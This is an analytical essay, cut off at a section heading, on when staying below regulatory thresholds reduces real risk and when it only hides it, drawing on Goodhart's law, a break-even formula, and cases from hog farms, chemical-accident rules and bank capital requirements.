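# When avoiding a regulatory threshold lowers the underlying risk and when it only hides it

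## How to tell whether staying below a threshold lowers risk

Many laws apply only above a threshold, which is a set value of a measured quantity such as size. A factory, farm or company above the threshold must install equipment, file reports and admit inspectors, while a slightly smaller one has lighter duties or none. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) lists environmental rules of this kind in Canada, China, the European Union, South Africa and the United States. Under the US Clean Air Act, the heavier duties usually begin at the capacity to emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. Many US drinking-water rules begin at 10,000 customers. The European Union's Seveso directives, which aim to prevent industrial disasters, begin at set quantities of dangerous substances such as chlorine.

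Some recent laws on artificial intelligence work the same way, placing extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that a computer adjusts, during training, to fit large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers as computers store them (here a count, not a speed).

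Avoidance is a lawful change that a company makes to bring or keep a measured quantity below a threshold, so that the duties attached to the threshold do not apply. Some avoidance removes the danger the legislators had in mind, as when a plant replaces a large tank of poison gas with a few cylinders. In other cases, called decoupling, the measured quantity falls but the danger stays the same or grows.

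### Why regulators count things

Regulators want to limit the underlying risk, which is the probability of the harm a rule exists to prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so rules use quantities that are easy to count and usually rise and fall with it, such as tonnes, animals, employees and arithmetic operations. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, builds a formal model on this premise. In the model, the government can see how much each firm produces but not how efficient the firm is, and the government cannot charge firms directly for the harm they do.

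There is a good case for exempting small operators from a rule. Part of the cost of compliance is fixed, as is part of the agency's cost of enforcement. A safety plan takes nearly as long to write for a small site as for a large one, and the small site has less income to pay for it. Sneeringer and Key (2010) point out in *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* that where a few large firms account for most of an industry, a size threshold saves the agency work and still brings most production under the rules. A threshold based on a count is also hard to dispute, and a firm can check whether it is below the threshold without a lawyer. Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, cites two US federal statutes that require agencies to consider exemptions or reduced standards for small businesses.

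The case for exempting small firms has limits. Small firms can cause more than their share of the damage because they are exempt, and fines and lawsuits deter them less when they have few assets to lose. Kaplow also proves that it can be best to exempt no firms, however much compliance costs.

### Bunching

If firms limit their size to avoid a threshold, the data will show an unusual number of them just below it, a pattern economists call bunching. The method for detecting it comes from research on taxation. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes two kinds of incentive that produce it: a kink, where the cost of each additional unit rises, and a notch, where crossing the threshold adds a lump-sum cost. A rule that requires a permit and a safety plan from every firm above a certain size creates a notch, because a firm that exceeds the threshold by one unit incurs the full cost of both.

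In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its manure rules for livestock operations above certain sizes. For farms that raise pigs to market weight, the threshold stayed at 2,500 animals. *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) compared the farm censuses of 2002 and 2007. The distribution of farm sizes was smooth across 2,500 in 2002 but had a sharp break there by 2007, even though farms in general had grown. Sneeringer and Key estimated that about 8% of the potentially regulated operations near the threshold had avoided the rules by staying under it, and up to 23% in some states. Few of these were large farms that had sold off pigs. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) found that the avoidance came primarily from new operations that opened just below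 the threshold.

Ozaltun and colleagues find the same clustering below thresholds of 10, 25 and 100 tons of potential emissions in preliminary results from permits for about 46,000 American industrial plants. The plants have a reason to stay below the threshold, since enforcement above it is half a standard deviation heavier on an index of inspections, violations and penalties.

Bunching just below a threshold is good evidence that the threshold affects what firms do, but it is not evidence that risk rose or fell. A cluster of farms with about 2,450 hogs each would look the same in the data whether staying at that size made nearby rivers cleaner or dirtier.

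### A correct count and a wrong conclusion

A farm can truthfully report 2,450 hogs, yet that count may be a poor guide to the danger the farm poses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in 1975. The law is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart made the narrower claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

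*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cannot see the true goal and so sets a threshold on a proxy for it. The paper distinguishes four ways the proxy can fail to track the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, selecting cases by the proxy also selects them by the error. Some sites will have low counts only because the count misses whatever makes them dangerous. This happens with any inexact measure, even when nobody is trying to avoid anything. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes cases into a range where the proxy no longer relates to the goal as it did before. One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Regulators face a similar problem when they base a threshold on existing designs and firms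 respond with designs that nobody had made before.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator intervenes on the system in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. If a school principal changes the test scores, for example, the scores rise without any pupil learning anything. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a (possibly untrue) story that British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the reward adds the regulator's measure to the agent's existing goals. The agent then looks for a cause of the measure that the regulator had assumed was fixed, and changes it. Most threshold avoidance is adversarial, with exemption as the reward, though an avoider may well use extremal or causal Goodhart to get it.

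In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Long tails favour harm. A regulatory threshold can also lead to harm for a simpler reason, because whoever gets below it is no longer subject to the safeguards that applied above it.

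*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) helps predict which way firms will move. It considers an employer whose worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. How burdensome the work is depends on the total attention all the tasks take, so rewarding one task more strongly draws attention away from the rest. In the paper's examples, teachers paid by test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the tested skills, and factory workers on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality or neglect the machines. The case for rewarding any one activity weakens as the competing activities become harder to measure, and sometimes a fixed wage works better than any incentive scheme. The employer can also restrict the competing activities directly.

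A regulatory threshold gives a firm a strong incentive to lower one easily measured quantity. The firm earns its exemption by lowering that quantity and earns nothing for reducing the danger in other ways, so it will presumably choose the cheapest way to stay below the threshold. Whether the cheapest way is also safe depends on the technology, so general suspicion of avoidance, or general trust in it, is of little use in judging a particular case.

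### The break-even condition

When a site leaves a regulated category, its risk changes in three ways. The measured quantity falls, which lowers risk. The operator may replace what the rule counts with something it does not count that carries the same risk or capability (substitution). And the law no longer requires the safeguards that it required above the threshold.

Suppose that harm is proportional to the measured quantity, and count risk in units such that one unit of quantity without safeguards carries one unit of risk. The site starts with quantity m0 under the rules and ends with m1 outside them. The rules remove a share e of the risk, and any substitute adds an amount S. Risk before the change is (1 − e) × m0, and afterwards it is m1 + S. Subtracting the one from the other gives

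change in risk = S + e × m0 − (m0 − m1)

Here S is the substitution, e × m0 is the protection lost, and m0 − m1 is the cut. With no substitution, risk falls only if

m1/m0 < 1 − e

In words, the proportional cut has to be larger than the proportional protection that the site gives up.

Kaplow's model implies the same condition. In it, each unit of output does harm hN if the firm is unregulated and a smaller harm hR if it is regulated. A firm that cuts its output from the regulated level qR to the exempt level qE changes its total harm from hR × qR to hN × qE. Kaplow observes that the net effect can go either way, since the firm produces less but does more harm per unit. Harm falls only if qE/qR is less than hR/hN, which equals 1 − e.

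Suppose a rule applies from 2,500 units and its safeguards remove 30% of the risk, so e = 0.3. A site with 2,600 units complies, and its risk is 0.7 × 2,600 = 1,820. If it then cuts its stock to 2,450 units and drops the safeguards, its risk rises 35% to 2,450. The smaller stock removes 150 units of risk, but dropping the safeguards adds 780. Without the safeguards, risk would fall only if the site cut its stock below 1,820 units, far below the threshold.

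The result in this example depends on two assumptions. The first is the value of e, which should cover only what the rules add to what the operator would do anyway. A site that keeps its sprinklers and alarms when it no longer has to loses less than 30%, and perhaps nothing. The second is the baseline. The calculation compares avoidance with compliance, which is right for a site that was complying or would have complied. Compared with never having had the rule, the same site has improved slightly, from 2,600 unprotected units to 2,450. According to Kaplow, a rule can be worth having even when every large firm shrinks to escape it and none ever complies, so that all of the benefit comes from avoidance. The rule's exemption level can even be the best one available in that case.

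Harm need not be proportional to quantity either. If the worst plausible accident empties one tank, a tenth tank adds less danger than the first did. Let harm grow as m raised to a power a, with a below 1 for this slower growth. The condition becomes

m1/m0 < (1 − e)^(1/a)

and it is harder to meet. With e = 0.3 and harm that grows as the square root of quantity (a = 0.5), the site must cut from 2,600 to below 1,274 before its risk falls. If harm hardly depends on quantity at all, almost no reduction short of closing the site will make up for the lost safeguards. Faster growth helps the avoider: where harm goes with the square of quantity, anything below about 2,175 is enough. Even then, 2,450 is not.

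A site that stops just below a threshold is suspect because the whole reward for avoidance comes from getting under the line, and any further reduction costs money and earns nothing. With few exceptions, Kaplow's bunched firms hold back only to remain exempt and would otherwise make more profit by expanding. The threshold therefore determines where the cut stops, regardless of how strong the safeguards are. Going from 2,600 to 2,450 is a cut of just under 6%, which lowers risk only if the rules were removing a smaller share of it than that, hardly enough to justify their paperwork.

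A reading of 2,450 is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because it doesn't show where the site started. A site that came down from 10,000 has cut its stock by three quarters and is well past break-even. Kaplow finds that when rules cost more to comply with, larger firms drop below the threshold, and their output falls by more. A new entrant has no starting point, so the comparison is with what the owner would have built otherwise, which could be a larger site with safeguards or nothing.

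Regulators have sometimes tried to prevent the loss of safeguards by making them permanent. Under the EPA's "once in, always in" policy on toxic air pollutants, a plant whose potential emissions had ever exceeded the threshold for a strict standard had to keep meeting that standard. *Time to Toss It Out?* (Freeman, 2017) criticized the policy as a long-standing regulatory overreach. In 2019 the EPA proposed to release such plants from the standard if they accepted limits that kept their potential emissions below the threshold. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Joint Environmental Petitioners Comments* objected that these plants would escape the strictest controls. By the break-even condition, each side is partly right. If controls had brought a plant down to 3 tons a year, a limit of 9 would let it legally triple its emissions while staying under a 10-ton threshold. But under a permanent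 duty, a plant that stops using the chemical gets no relief, so its owner has less reason to stop.

Kaplow's theoretical solution is to tax the harm from both regulated and exempt firms, with a higher rate per unit of output for exempt firms. Firms could then choose freely whether to be regulated, because they would pay for the harm they cause either way. Kaplow acknowledges that such taxes are not in general use.

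### Five questions to ask of each case

Regulators seldom know e precisely, and they know the amount of substitution even less well. They can instead ask five questions that address the same issue using evidence that is easier to find.

1. Does the quantity cause the harm? Potential emissions under the Clean Air Act are a ceiling, which depends on a plant's design, its control equipment and its permitted hours. Plants near the threshold actually emit only about a fifth of it, on Ozaltun and colleagues' figures. A plant could therefore give up hours that it never worked, and lower its potential without changing what leaves the chimney.

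2. Can something that the rule does not count replace it? If the operator replaces half of what it removes with an uncounted equivalent, only half of the cut is real. With e = 0.3 the site would then have to cut by more than 60%. Once substitution reaches 70%, no cut is large enough.

3. Is the cut large? The comparison to make is with the protection lost. The distance to the threshold is irrelevant to it.

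4. Does it last? If a site is below the line on the day of the count and back above it the next week, its risk has fallen for a few days, and it may have shed its safeguards for the year.

5. Does the risk stay inside the boundary that the regulator measures? Production can move to another site, another owner or another country. Kaplow cites evidence from the United States that production moved to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air.

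Most of the answers combine in a single inequality. Let c be the proportional cut, f the fraction of the year for which it lasts, s the share of the removed quantity that comes back as a substitute or reappears elsewhere, and e the proportion by which the safeguards reduce risk. If the safeguards lapse for the whole year, risk falls only when f × c × (1 − s) is greater than e. For example, if a site halves its stock for nine months of the year and replaces a fifth of what it removed, the left side is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3. If the safeguards had reduced risk by 30%, the site's risk is unchanged.

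These questions can be applied to hog farms in Iowa, which raises about a third of American hogs. The regulated quantity, herd size, does affect harm. In a working paper, Palandri finds that one more livestock operation in an Iowa drainage area raises total phosphorus downstream by 6.0%, that the damage from such farms increases with herd size, and that it is detectable even from farms below the federal permitting threshold. Most of the farms that avoided the threshold were new, so there was often no reduction in herd size to assess. Duration is a minor concern because a barn built for 2,400 pigs tends to stay that size. The problems are replacement and the boundary of the rule. Pigs on a second exempt farm can fully replace pigs on a large regulated one, and the rule counts animals on each farm separately, although the river collects runoff from all of them.

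Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025), in *Size-based regulation and water quality*, linked regulatory records of Iowa's livestock farms to readings from pollution monitors downstream. After the 2003 rules, ammonia concentrations downstream of the large hog farms fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. The drop was largest in months of heavy rain, which is consistent with fewer spills and less runoff. They found little or no improvement in phosphorus or dissolved oxygen. The safeguards therefore reduced some pollution where they applied, although stream monitors also pick up other sources and cannot be used to measure e for a single farm. Pollution increased downstream of the mid-sized farms, which were exempt. According to Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), the rules had encouraged many small and mid-sized operations to enter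 the industry under the cutoff, and over time their growing number offset the gains from the largest farms. The overall effect on water quality was not statistically different from zero.

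## Hazardous chemicals kept below the regulated quantity

Rules on hazardous chemicals are based on the quantity a site holds, which tracks the underlying risk unusually closely. A tank of chlorine gas can do nearly all of its harm in one accident, and that accident cannot release more than the tank holds. Hog farms, by contrast, pollute rivers gradually through manure that escapes the fields. Some of the best examples of threshold avoidance that made people safer therefore come from chemical regulation.

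### The rules and their thresholds

The main American rule on chemical accidents is the EPA's Risk Management Program, which Congress ordered in 1990 in section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, six years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, caused the deadliest industrial accident on record. The EPA lists 140 toxic or flammable substances and sets a threshold for each in pounds: 2,500 for chlorine, 10,000 for pure ammonia, and 500 for the poisonous gas phosgene. The program covers a site that has more than the threshold amount in a single process at any one time. A process can be one vessel, a set of connected vessels, or separate vessels so close together that one accident could involve them all. The EPA does not add together amounts held in processes that stand well apart.

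An operator above the threshold must model the worst release the process could produce, compile a five-year accident history, run a prevention programme, prepare for emergencies, and file a plan with the EPA and renew it at least every five years. The prevention programme includes maintenance, training and written procedures. Duties are lighter where the worst release would not reach the public.

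Chlorine is often sold in steel containers that hold 2,000 pounds. A small waterworks with one container is below the threshold, but a second container in the same room puts it above. The threshold applies to the largest amount present at any one time, so a site cannot avoid regulation by being nearly empty on the day of an inspection.

The European Union's Seveso directive sets two thresholds for each substance. For chlorine, the lower one is 10 tonnes, almost nine times the American figure, and the upper one is 25 tonnes. Operators in the lower tier must notify the authorities and write an accident-prevention policy. Those in the upper tier must also submit a full safety report and draw up an emergency plan for the site. The directive counts stocks across the whole establishment and adds up different substances as fractions of their thresholds. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine (0.6 of the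 lower threshold) and 25 tonnes of ammonia (0.5 of it) is in the lower tier because the fractions sum to 1.1, even though it is below the threshold for each chemical. The American program doesn't add substances together, so an operator can stay out of it by holding several poisons, each below its own threshold.

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up a separate American programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), to deal with attack and theft. Its thresholds worked differently, because a site that crossed one only had to report its holdings. Officials then judged which sites were high-risk. By June 2023, the date of the last figures, more than 45,000 sites had reported since 2007 and CFATS covered 3,242 of them, according to *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics* from CISA, the DHS agency that ran the programme. The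 covered sites had to meet 18 security standards and admit inspectors.

CFATS ended in July 2023, when its legal authority expired. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). *Chemical Security* (September 2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that site owners now decide for themselves what security they need. The number of CISA staff working on the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 in a year.

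The Risk Management Program is still in force, but the EPA wants to shrink it. The agency tightened the rules in 2017, repealed much of that in 2019, and tightened them again in 2024. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February, would cut back the 2024 version, including the duty on some plants to study safer technologies. In an August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane counted 14 substantive issues in the proposal and expected a final rule before the end of the year. The proposal's entry in the Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda estimates that industry would save about $235 million to $242 million a year. According to the entry, the EPA wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the standards reduce accidental releases. If the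 agency is right about the data, nobody knows how much protection a site loses when it leaves the program.

### What a smaller stock can and cannot release

The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed up the argument for small stocks in the title of a 1978 article, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*, written after a chemical works at Flixborough, England, exploded in 1974. Most plants tried to control large stocks with alarms, valves and trained operators, all of which can fail. Kletz proposed designing plants so that they did not need large stocks. Bhopal later became the most cited example, since the chemical that leaked there was an intermediate that was convenient to store but did not strictly need to be stored.

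Engineers call this approach inherent safety and usually divide it into four strategies: use less of a hazardous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it in a milder form (such as diluted or chilled), and simplify the plant so that fewer things can go wrong. Using less of a substance or replacing it can help a plant get below a quantity threshold. Using a milder form helps only if the list sets a minimum concentration, and simplifying the plant doesn't help.

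Suppose a gas is dangerous above some concentration C. A release of mass M can raise at most a volume M/C of air to that concentration, so halving the stock halves that maximum volume. Weather, terrain and the speed of the leak determine how close a real accident comes to the maximum, but they cannot raise it. In the EPA's worst-case scenario for toxic gases, the largest single vessel or pipe empties in ten minutes.

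Keeping a chemical below the regulated quantity limits the size of an accident but doesn't show how likely one is. A neglected small tank may leak more often than a well-kept large one. The limit depends on the largest amount that can escape at once. An operator who divides one tank's contents equally among ten tanks, far enough apart that a single fire cannot reach two of them, cuts the worst release by nine tenths while keeping the same total on site. That is a real reduction in the worst case, and under the definition of a process, the tanks count separately unless they share a pipe.

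### Blue Plains

In September 2001, Blue Plains, the sewage works for Washington, D.C. and some of its suburbs, kept ten rail cars of toxic chemicals on site. One full 90-ton car of chlorine holds 72 times the federal threshold. The plant disinfected water with chlorine, then neutralized the chlorine with sulfur dioxide. The Washington Post's *Fearing Attack, Blue Plains Ceases Toxic Chemical Use*, published two months after the attacks of 11 September, reported that managers removed up to 900 tons of the two chemicals in eight weeks and prepared to disinfect with bleach through temporary pipes.

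The EPA had suggested leaving the chemicals in place and protecting them with barricades, garages or buried tanks, but the plant's engineers judged these options unworkable or too slow. Bleach (sodium hypochlorite solution) works as well as chlorine gas and does not evaporate into a poisonous cloud. The plant needs more of it, however, and its annual chemical budget was to rise from $750,000 to $1.25 million. The temporary equipment cost nearly $1 million.

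The switch does well on the five questions from the previous section. The stored gas was the source of the danger, the plant removed all of it, and a permanent conversion due for completion in December 2002 made a return to gas unlikely. The plant did drop some safeguards afterwards. Beyond Pesticides, a campaign group, reports that GAO found Blue Plains could do without its round-the-clock police and some of its emergency planning and regulatory paperwork. But most of those precautions existed because of the gas, so dropping them reduced safety only slightly.

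The case is weaker as evidence that thresholds work. Neighbours and campaigners had urged the plant to give up chlorine gas since 1991, and it was already part-way through a $20 million conversion when the attacks came. The Risk Management Program had applied since 1999, but it was fear of an attack that led managers to empty the rail cars. They would not say where the chemicals had gone, and they had discussed dispersing the cars to more secure sites, so at least part of the danger may have just been moved elsewhere for some weeks.

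### Counting the sites that left

Blue Plains was one of many large wastewater plants that did not use chlorine gas. In a GAO survey of more than 200 such plants, over half of those that replied did not use it. Some of them may never have used it, so the figure does not show how many switched.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, looked for conversions directly. *Preventing Toxic Terrorism* (2006) identified 284 facilities in 47 states that had greatly reduced the danger to their neighbours by changing chemicals or processes or by moving to a safer location. About half of those that gave a cost had spent less than $100,000. The survey shows that switching is feasible in many kinds of business and often cheap. It cannot show how common switching is, because the Center was looking for successes to publicize. The Center had no reason to include a plant that had merely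 swapped a large tank for a smaller one with more deliveries. Moving to a safer location may protect a great many people, but it does not reduce the amount of chemical stored.

Spaulding (2012), testifying to Congress for the Department of Homeland Security, said that more than 1,800 sites had removed all their "chemicals of interest" since the CFATS programme began, and that more than 900 others had cut their holdings enough to lose high-risk status. The department's *Statement for the Record* (2013) reported that more than 3,000 sites had eliminated, reduced or modified their holdings of certain chemicals. The later total is not directly comparable with the earlier two because it includes modifications, which could mean using a weaker solution of the same substance.

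These are large numbers beside the 3,242 sites that CFATS covered at the end, and they are good evidence that the programme's duties gave owners a reason to reconsider what they stored. But they have serious gaps as measures of risk. They count sites rather than pounds of chemicals, so a warehouse that gave up a few drums counts as much as a refinery that emptied a tank farm. They also do not separate the effect of the rules from that of the recession, which closed or shrank many plants in the same years. CISA lists sale and closure among the typical reasons a site stopped being high-risk.

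Some owners also consolidated their chemicals in fewer places. *Securing Our Nation's Chemical Facilities* (Wilson, 2019) is testimony given to a House subcommittee for the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of labour unions and environmental groups. As transcribed in the podcast *How to Prevent Death by Chemical Explosion (CFATS)*, the testimony lists consolidation among the ways thousands of sites had reduced their use of dangerous chemicals. Consolidation can help, since one guarded store is easier to protect than five unguarded ones. But if two regulated sites with 3,000 pounds each pool their stocks at one of them, the number of regulated sites falls by one while the total stays at 6,000 pounds and the worst possible release doubles.

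The official counts also left out sites that never reported, and more sites held ammonium nitrate than had reported it. A fertilizer depot in West, Texas, where ammonium nitrate exploded in April 2013, had not reported its stock to DHS. *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)* (Anderson, 2019) summarized five GAO reviews of the programme, and one concern in those reviews was whether DHS had found all the sites it should regulate.

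Since July 2023, no one has been able to tell whether the reductions lasted. A site that emptied its tanks in 2010 to avoid CFATS can now refill them without telling DHS, and officials told GAO that they cannot collect the information needed to identify high-risk sites. GAO asked to examine the old data, but CISA no longer keeps them in a form the auditors could readily use. Reductions that involved new equipment, like the one at Blue Plains, have probably lasted, but those made by ordering less may not have.

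### Where the risk can go

A plant that needs the same amount of chlorine each year but stores less of it must take delivery more often. Workers then connect and disconnect hoses or containers more often, and each connection is a chance for a leak. Suppose a site uses T pounds a year in deliveries of q pounds, with about q pounds on hand. It receives T/q deliveries. Let p be the chance that a delivery goes wrong, r the yearly chance that the stored stock leaks, and assume for simplicity that any accident releases the whole of q. The expected release in a year is

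r × q + (T/q) × p × q = r × q + p × T

Smaller deliveries make accidents smaller but proportionately more frequent, so delivery size cancels out of the second term and only the storage term falls.

For example, a site that uses 40,000 pounds a year might replace its 10,000-pound tank with 2,000-pound containers, kept one at a time, to get below the threshold. Deliveries would rise from 4 a year to 20. If p and r are both one in a thousand, the expected release falls from 10 + 40 = 50 pounds to 2 + 40 = 42. That is a 16% reduction, although the stock falls by 80%. The change would then raise the risk, under the break-even condition, if the program's safeguards had been removing more than 16% of it.

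The probabilities are invented, and the change could be better than the example suggests for two reasons. One release of 10,000 pounds may do more harm than five of 2,000, since it can overwhelm the emergency services or reach a town that the smaller clouds would not. Swapping a sealed container may also be safer than pumping from a tanker. Still, the example shows that tank size is a poor measure of the risk at a site whose consumption has not changed. At Blue Plains, both terms fell to zero because the plant stopped using chlorine gas.

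More deliveries also mean more traffic. A tank too small to take a rail car's load has to be filled by truck, on roads that may run through towns. The American program does not cover transport, including storage "incident to transportation", so a loaded rail car waiting in a yard can fall outside it, even though the same car would count if it were connected to a plant's pipework. Seveso has a similar exclusion. In *Conflicts and Decisions in the Search for Inherently Safer Process Options* (1995), Hendershot treats such conflicts as a normal part of design, because a change that reduces one hazard often increases another, and engineers have to compare them across the whole system. The Center for American Progress' *Toxic Trains and the Terrorist Threat* (2007) surveyed 62 water plants, some of which had stopped receiving chlorine by rail and others of which had no plans to stop. It recommended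 that regulators make facilities include transport in their security assessments and plans.

When a waterworks switches from chlorine gas to bleach, its supplier can end up holding the chlorine instead. Bleach is made by dissolving chlorine in sodium hydroxide, so the bleach factory needs more chlorine. If the factory makes its chlorine on site and uses it at once, it stores little. A factory that buys chlorine by rail brings back some of the shipments that the waterworks gave up. However, its stock is likely to be above the threshold, and so subject to the safeguards that apply there, and the factory may be further from a city. Nationally, the benefit of the switch is therefore smaller than the fall in gas at the waterworks, though probably still large.

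Switching to a substance that isn't on the list is harder to see. The EPA lists ammonia dissolved in water only at concentrations of 20% or more, so suppliers sell a 19% solution. For a power station that previously stored pure ammonia under pressure, changing to this solution is a real improvement, because it gives off gas much more slowly. For one that used a 21% solution, the change reduces the risk very little. Dilution also adds traffic, because a buyer moving from a 29% solution to 19% needs about one and a half times as much liquid to get the same amount of ammonia.

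The fertilizer depot in West, Texas, was in the Risk Management Program because of its ammonia, but the explosion that killed 15 people there came from ammonium nitrate, a solid fertilizer that the program does not list. The owner had not chosen ammonium nitrate to avoid the rule. If an owner did replace a listed chemical with an unlisted explosive, though, the EPA would record the site as having left the program.

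Nobody seems to have measured how much chemical risk moves in these ways. The closest measurement is of routine pollution. Matthew Gibson's *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (2019) studied plants that came under stricter air rules because their county failed a national air-quality standard. It compared them with plants not under the stricter rules, using the Toxics Release Inventory, in which plants report their annual releases to air, water and land. The regulated plants increased their releases to water by 105%, and the ratio of their water releases to their air releases rose by 177%. Emissions also moved within companies. When an average plant came under regulation, air emissions at the same firm's unregulated plants rose by 11%.

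The air rules could have reduced total releases even though water releases doubled, because the percentage changes in air and water have different bases. If water releases grew to 2.05 times their old level while the ratio of water to air releases grew to 2.77 times, air releases must have fallen to about 2.05/2.77, or 74%, of what they were. A plant that had released 100 pounds into the air and 10 into the river would then release 26 pounds less into the air and 10.5 more into the river, offsetting about 40% of the air reduction. If it had released only 1 pound into the river, the offset would be 4%. This is a rough calculation from average effects, and a pound in a river may do more or less harm than a pound in the air. It suggests that studies of substitution at chemical sites should measure pounds and follow the same owners across every medium and location.

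### Duties and accidents below the threshold

A site that leaves the Risk Management Program is still subject to the general duty clause in Section 112(r). The clause requires anyone who handles an extremely hazardous substance, in any amount, to identify the hazards, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences of any release. The EPA has used the clause against refrigeration plants with less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia.

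Other rules have lower thresholds. The federal workplace-safety standard for dangerous processes starts at 1,500 pounds of chlorine, so a private plant with one 2,000-pound container may be outside the EPA's program and still need a hazard analysis, maintenance records and trained operators. Federal workplace law does not cover city and state employees, who run many waterworks, although some states apply equivalent rules to them. Under a 1986 law on emergency planning, a site with as little as 100 pounds of chlorine has to notify state and local officials. A site that stays at 2,499 pounds therefore loses only the protection that the EPA's program adds to these rules.

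The rules that apply above the threshold add something to the general duty to operate safely. That duty is easiest to enforce after an accident or a tip-off, because a site below the threshold files no plan with the EPA and the agency may not know the site exists. The operator has to work out what "safe" requires, usually from industry standards, and does not have to send anyone a worst-case analysis. Careful firms will do much the same work after dropping below the threshold, but those most likely to cut corners will no longer have a filing deadline and the prospect of a routine inspection to make them do it.

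CFATS had no equivalent of the general duty clause. Officials told GAO that CFATS inspectors used to find unmonitored intrusion alarms and incomplete background checks, and CISA now has no authority to order sites to fix such problems. The programme ended for about 3,200 sites on the same day, which might have made it possible to test how much its safeguards helped, but as of June 2026 CISA had not assessed the effects.

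No one appears to have published an accident rate for American sites just below the Risk Management Program's thresholds. Only sites in the program submit five-year accident histories. Since 2020 the Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, has required any fixed site to report serious releases, however much of a chemical it holds. But calculating a rate also requires the number of sites that could have had an accident. State files under the 1986 law contain much of that information. Someone could match these files with the Board's reports and compare sites holding 2,000 pounds of chlorine with sites holding 3,000. Until then, the case for a particular reduction has to rest on how much of the chemical the owner stopped using and where the rest went.

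## Banks that shrink, shrink for a day, or move assets elsewhere

A bank can shrink much faster than a chemical works can get rid of its chlorine, which takes trucks, pumps and often weeks of labour. The bank can end billions of dollars of overnight loans in a day, and it can transfer assets to another company by signing a contract. It can lower its regulated figure in several ways, which have very different effects on risk. It can grow more slowly for years. It can shrink around the date when regulators measure it and expand again afterwards. Or it can move assets into a company that the rule does not count, while promising to cover that company's losses. Large banks report their balance sheets every quarter, so economists have measured these responses more closely than anyone has measured chemical stocks.

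### What a bank's size indicates

Much of bank regulation concerns capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $8 of capital and $92 of deposits and other borrowing can lose $8 before its depositors and lenders lose anything. Bank owners generally consider capital an expensive way to fund loans, so a rule that requires more of it from banks above a certain size gives a bank a reason to stay below that size.

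Size is a better guide to the damage a bank's failure would do than to the chance that it fails. A huge bank has more depositors, more borrowers and more debts to other banks, but it may be managed more cautiously than a small one. The Federal Reserve allowed for this when it set extra capital requirements for the largest banks in 2015. It wanted each of them to hold enough capital that its underlying risk would be about the same as that of a large bank outside the group. By this standard, a bank whose failure would do three times as much harm as another's should be a third as likely to fail.

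Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion of assets. A 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules under it had loosened the requirements for most banks with less than $250 billion of assets. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. When customers learned of the losses, they withdrew $42 billion in a day.

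When the Federal Reserve (2023) announced the results of its review, it blamed Silicon Valley Bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also blamed its own supervisors, who had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. KQED reported that the review attributed part of the trouble to the 2019 changes and to a shift towards less assertive supervision. Higher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to the passage of the review quoted in RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

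This case shows the limits of size as a measure of risk, but it is not an example of avoidance. The bank roughly tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021, but was still about $40 billion below the threshold for the heavier rules when it failed. Its total assets did not show that its depositors were likely to leave together or that its bonds had lost value, and they were also a poor guide to the damage its failure would do. *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank* (Zahn, 2023) reports that the review faulted supervisors for not anticipating the threat to the wider system. The government guaranteed every deposit at the bank, even though its rules had treated the bank as less important.

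### How regulators score the largest banks

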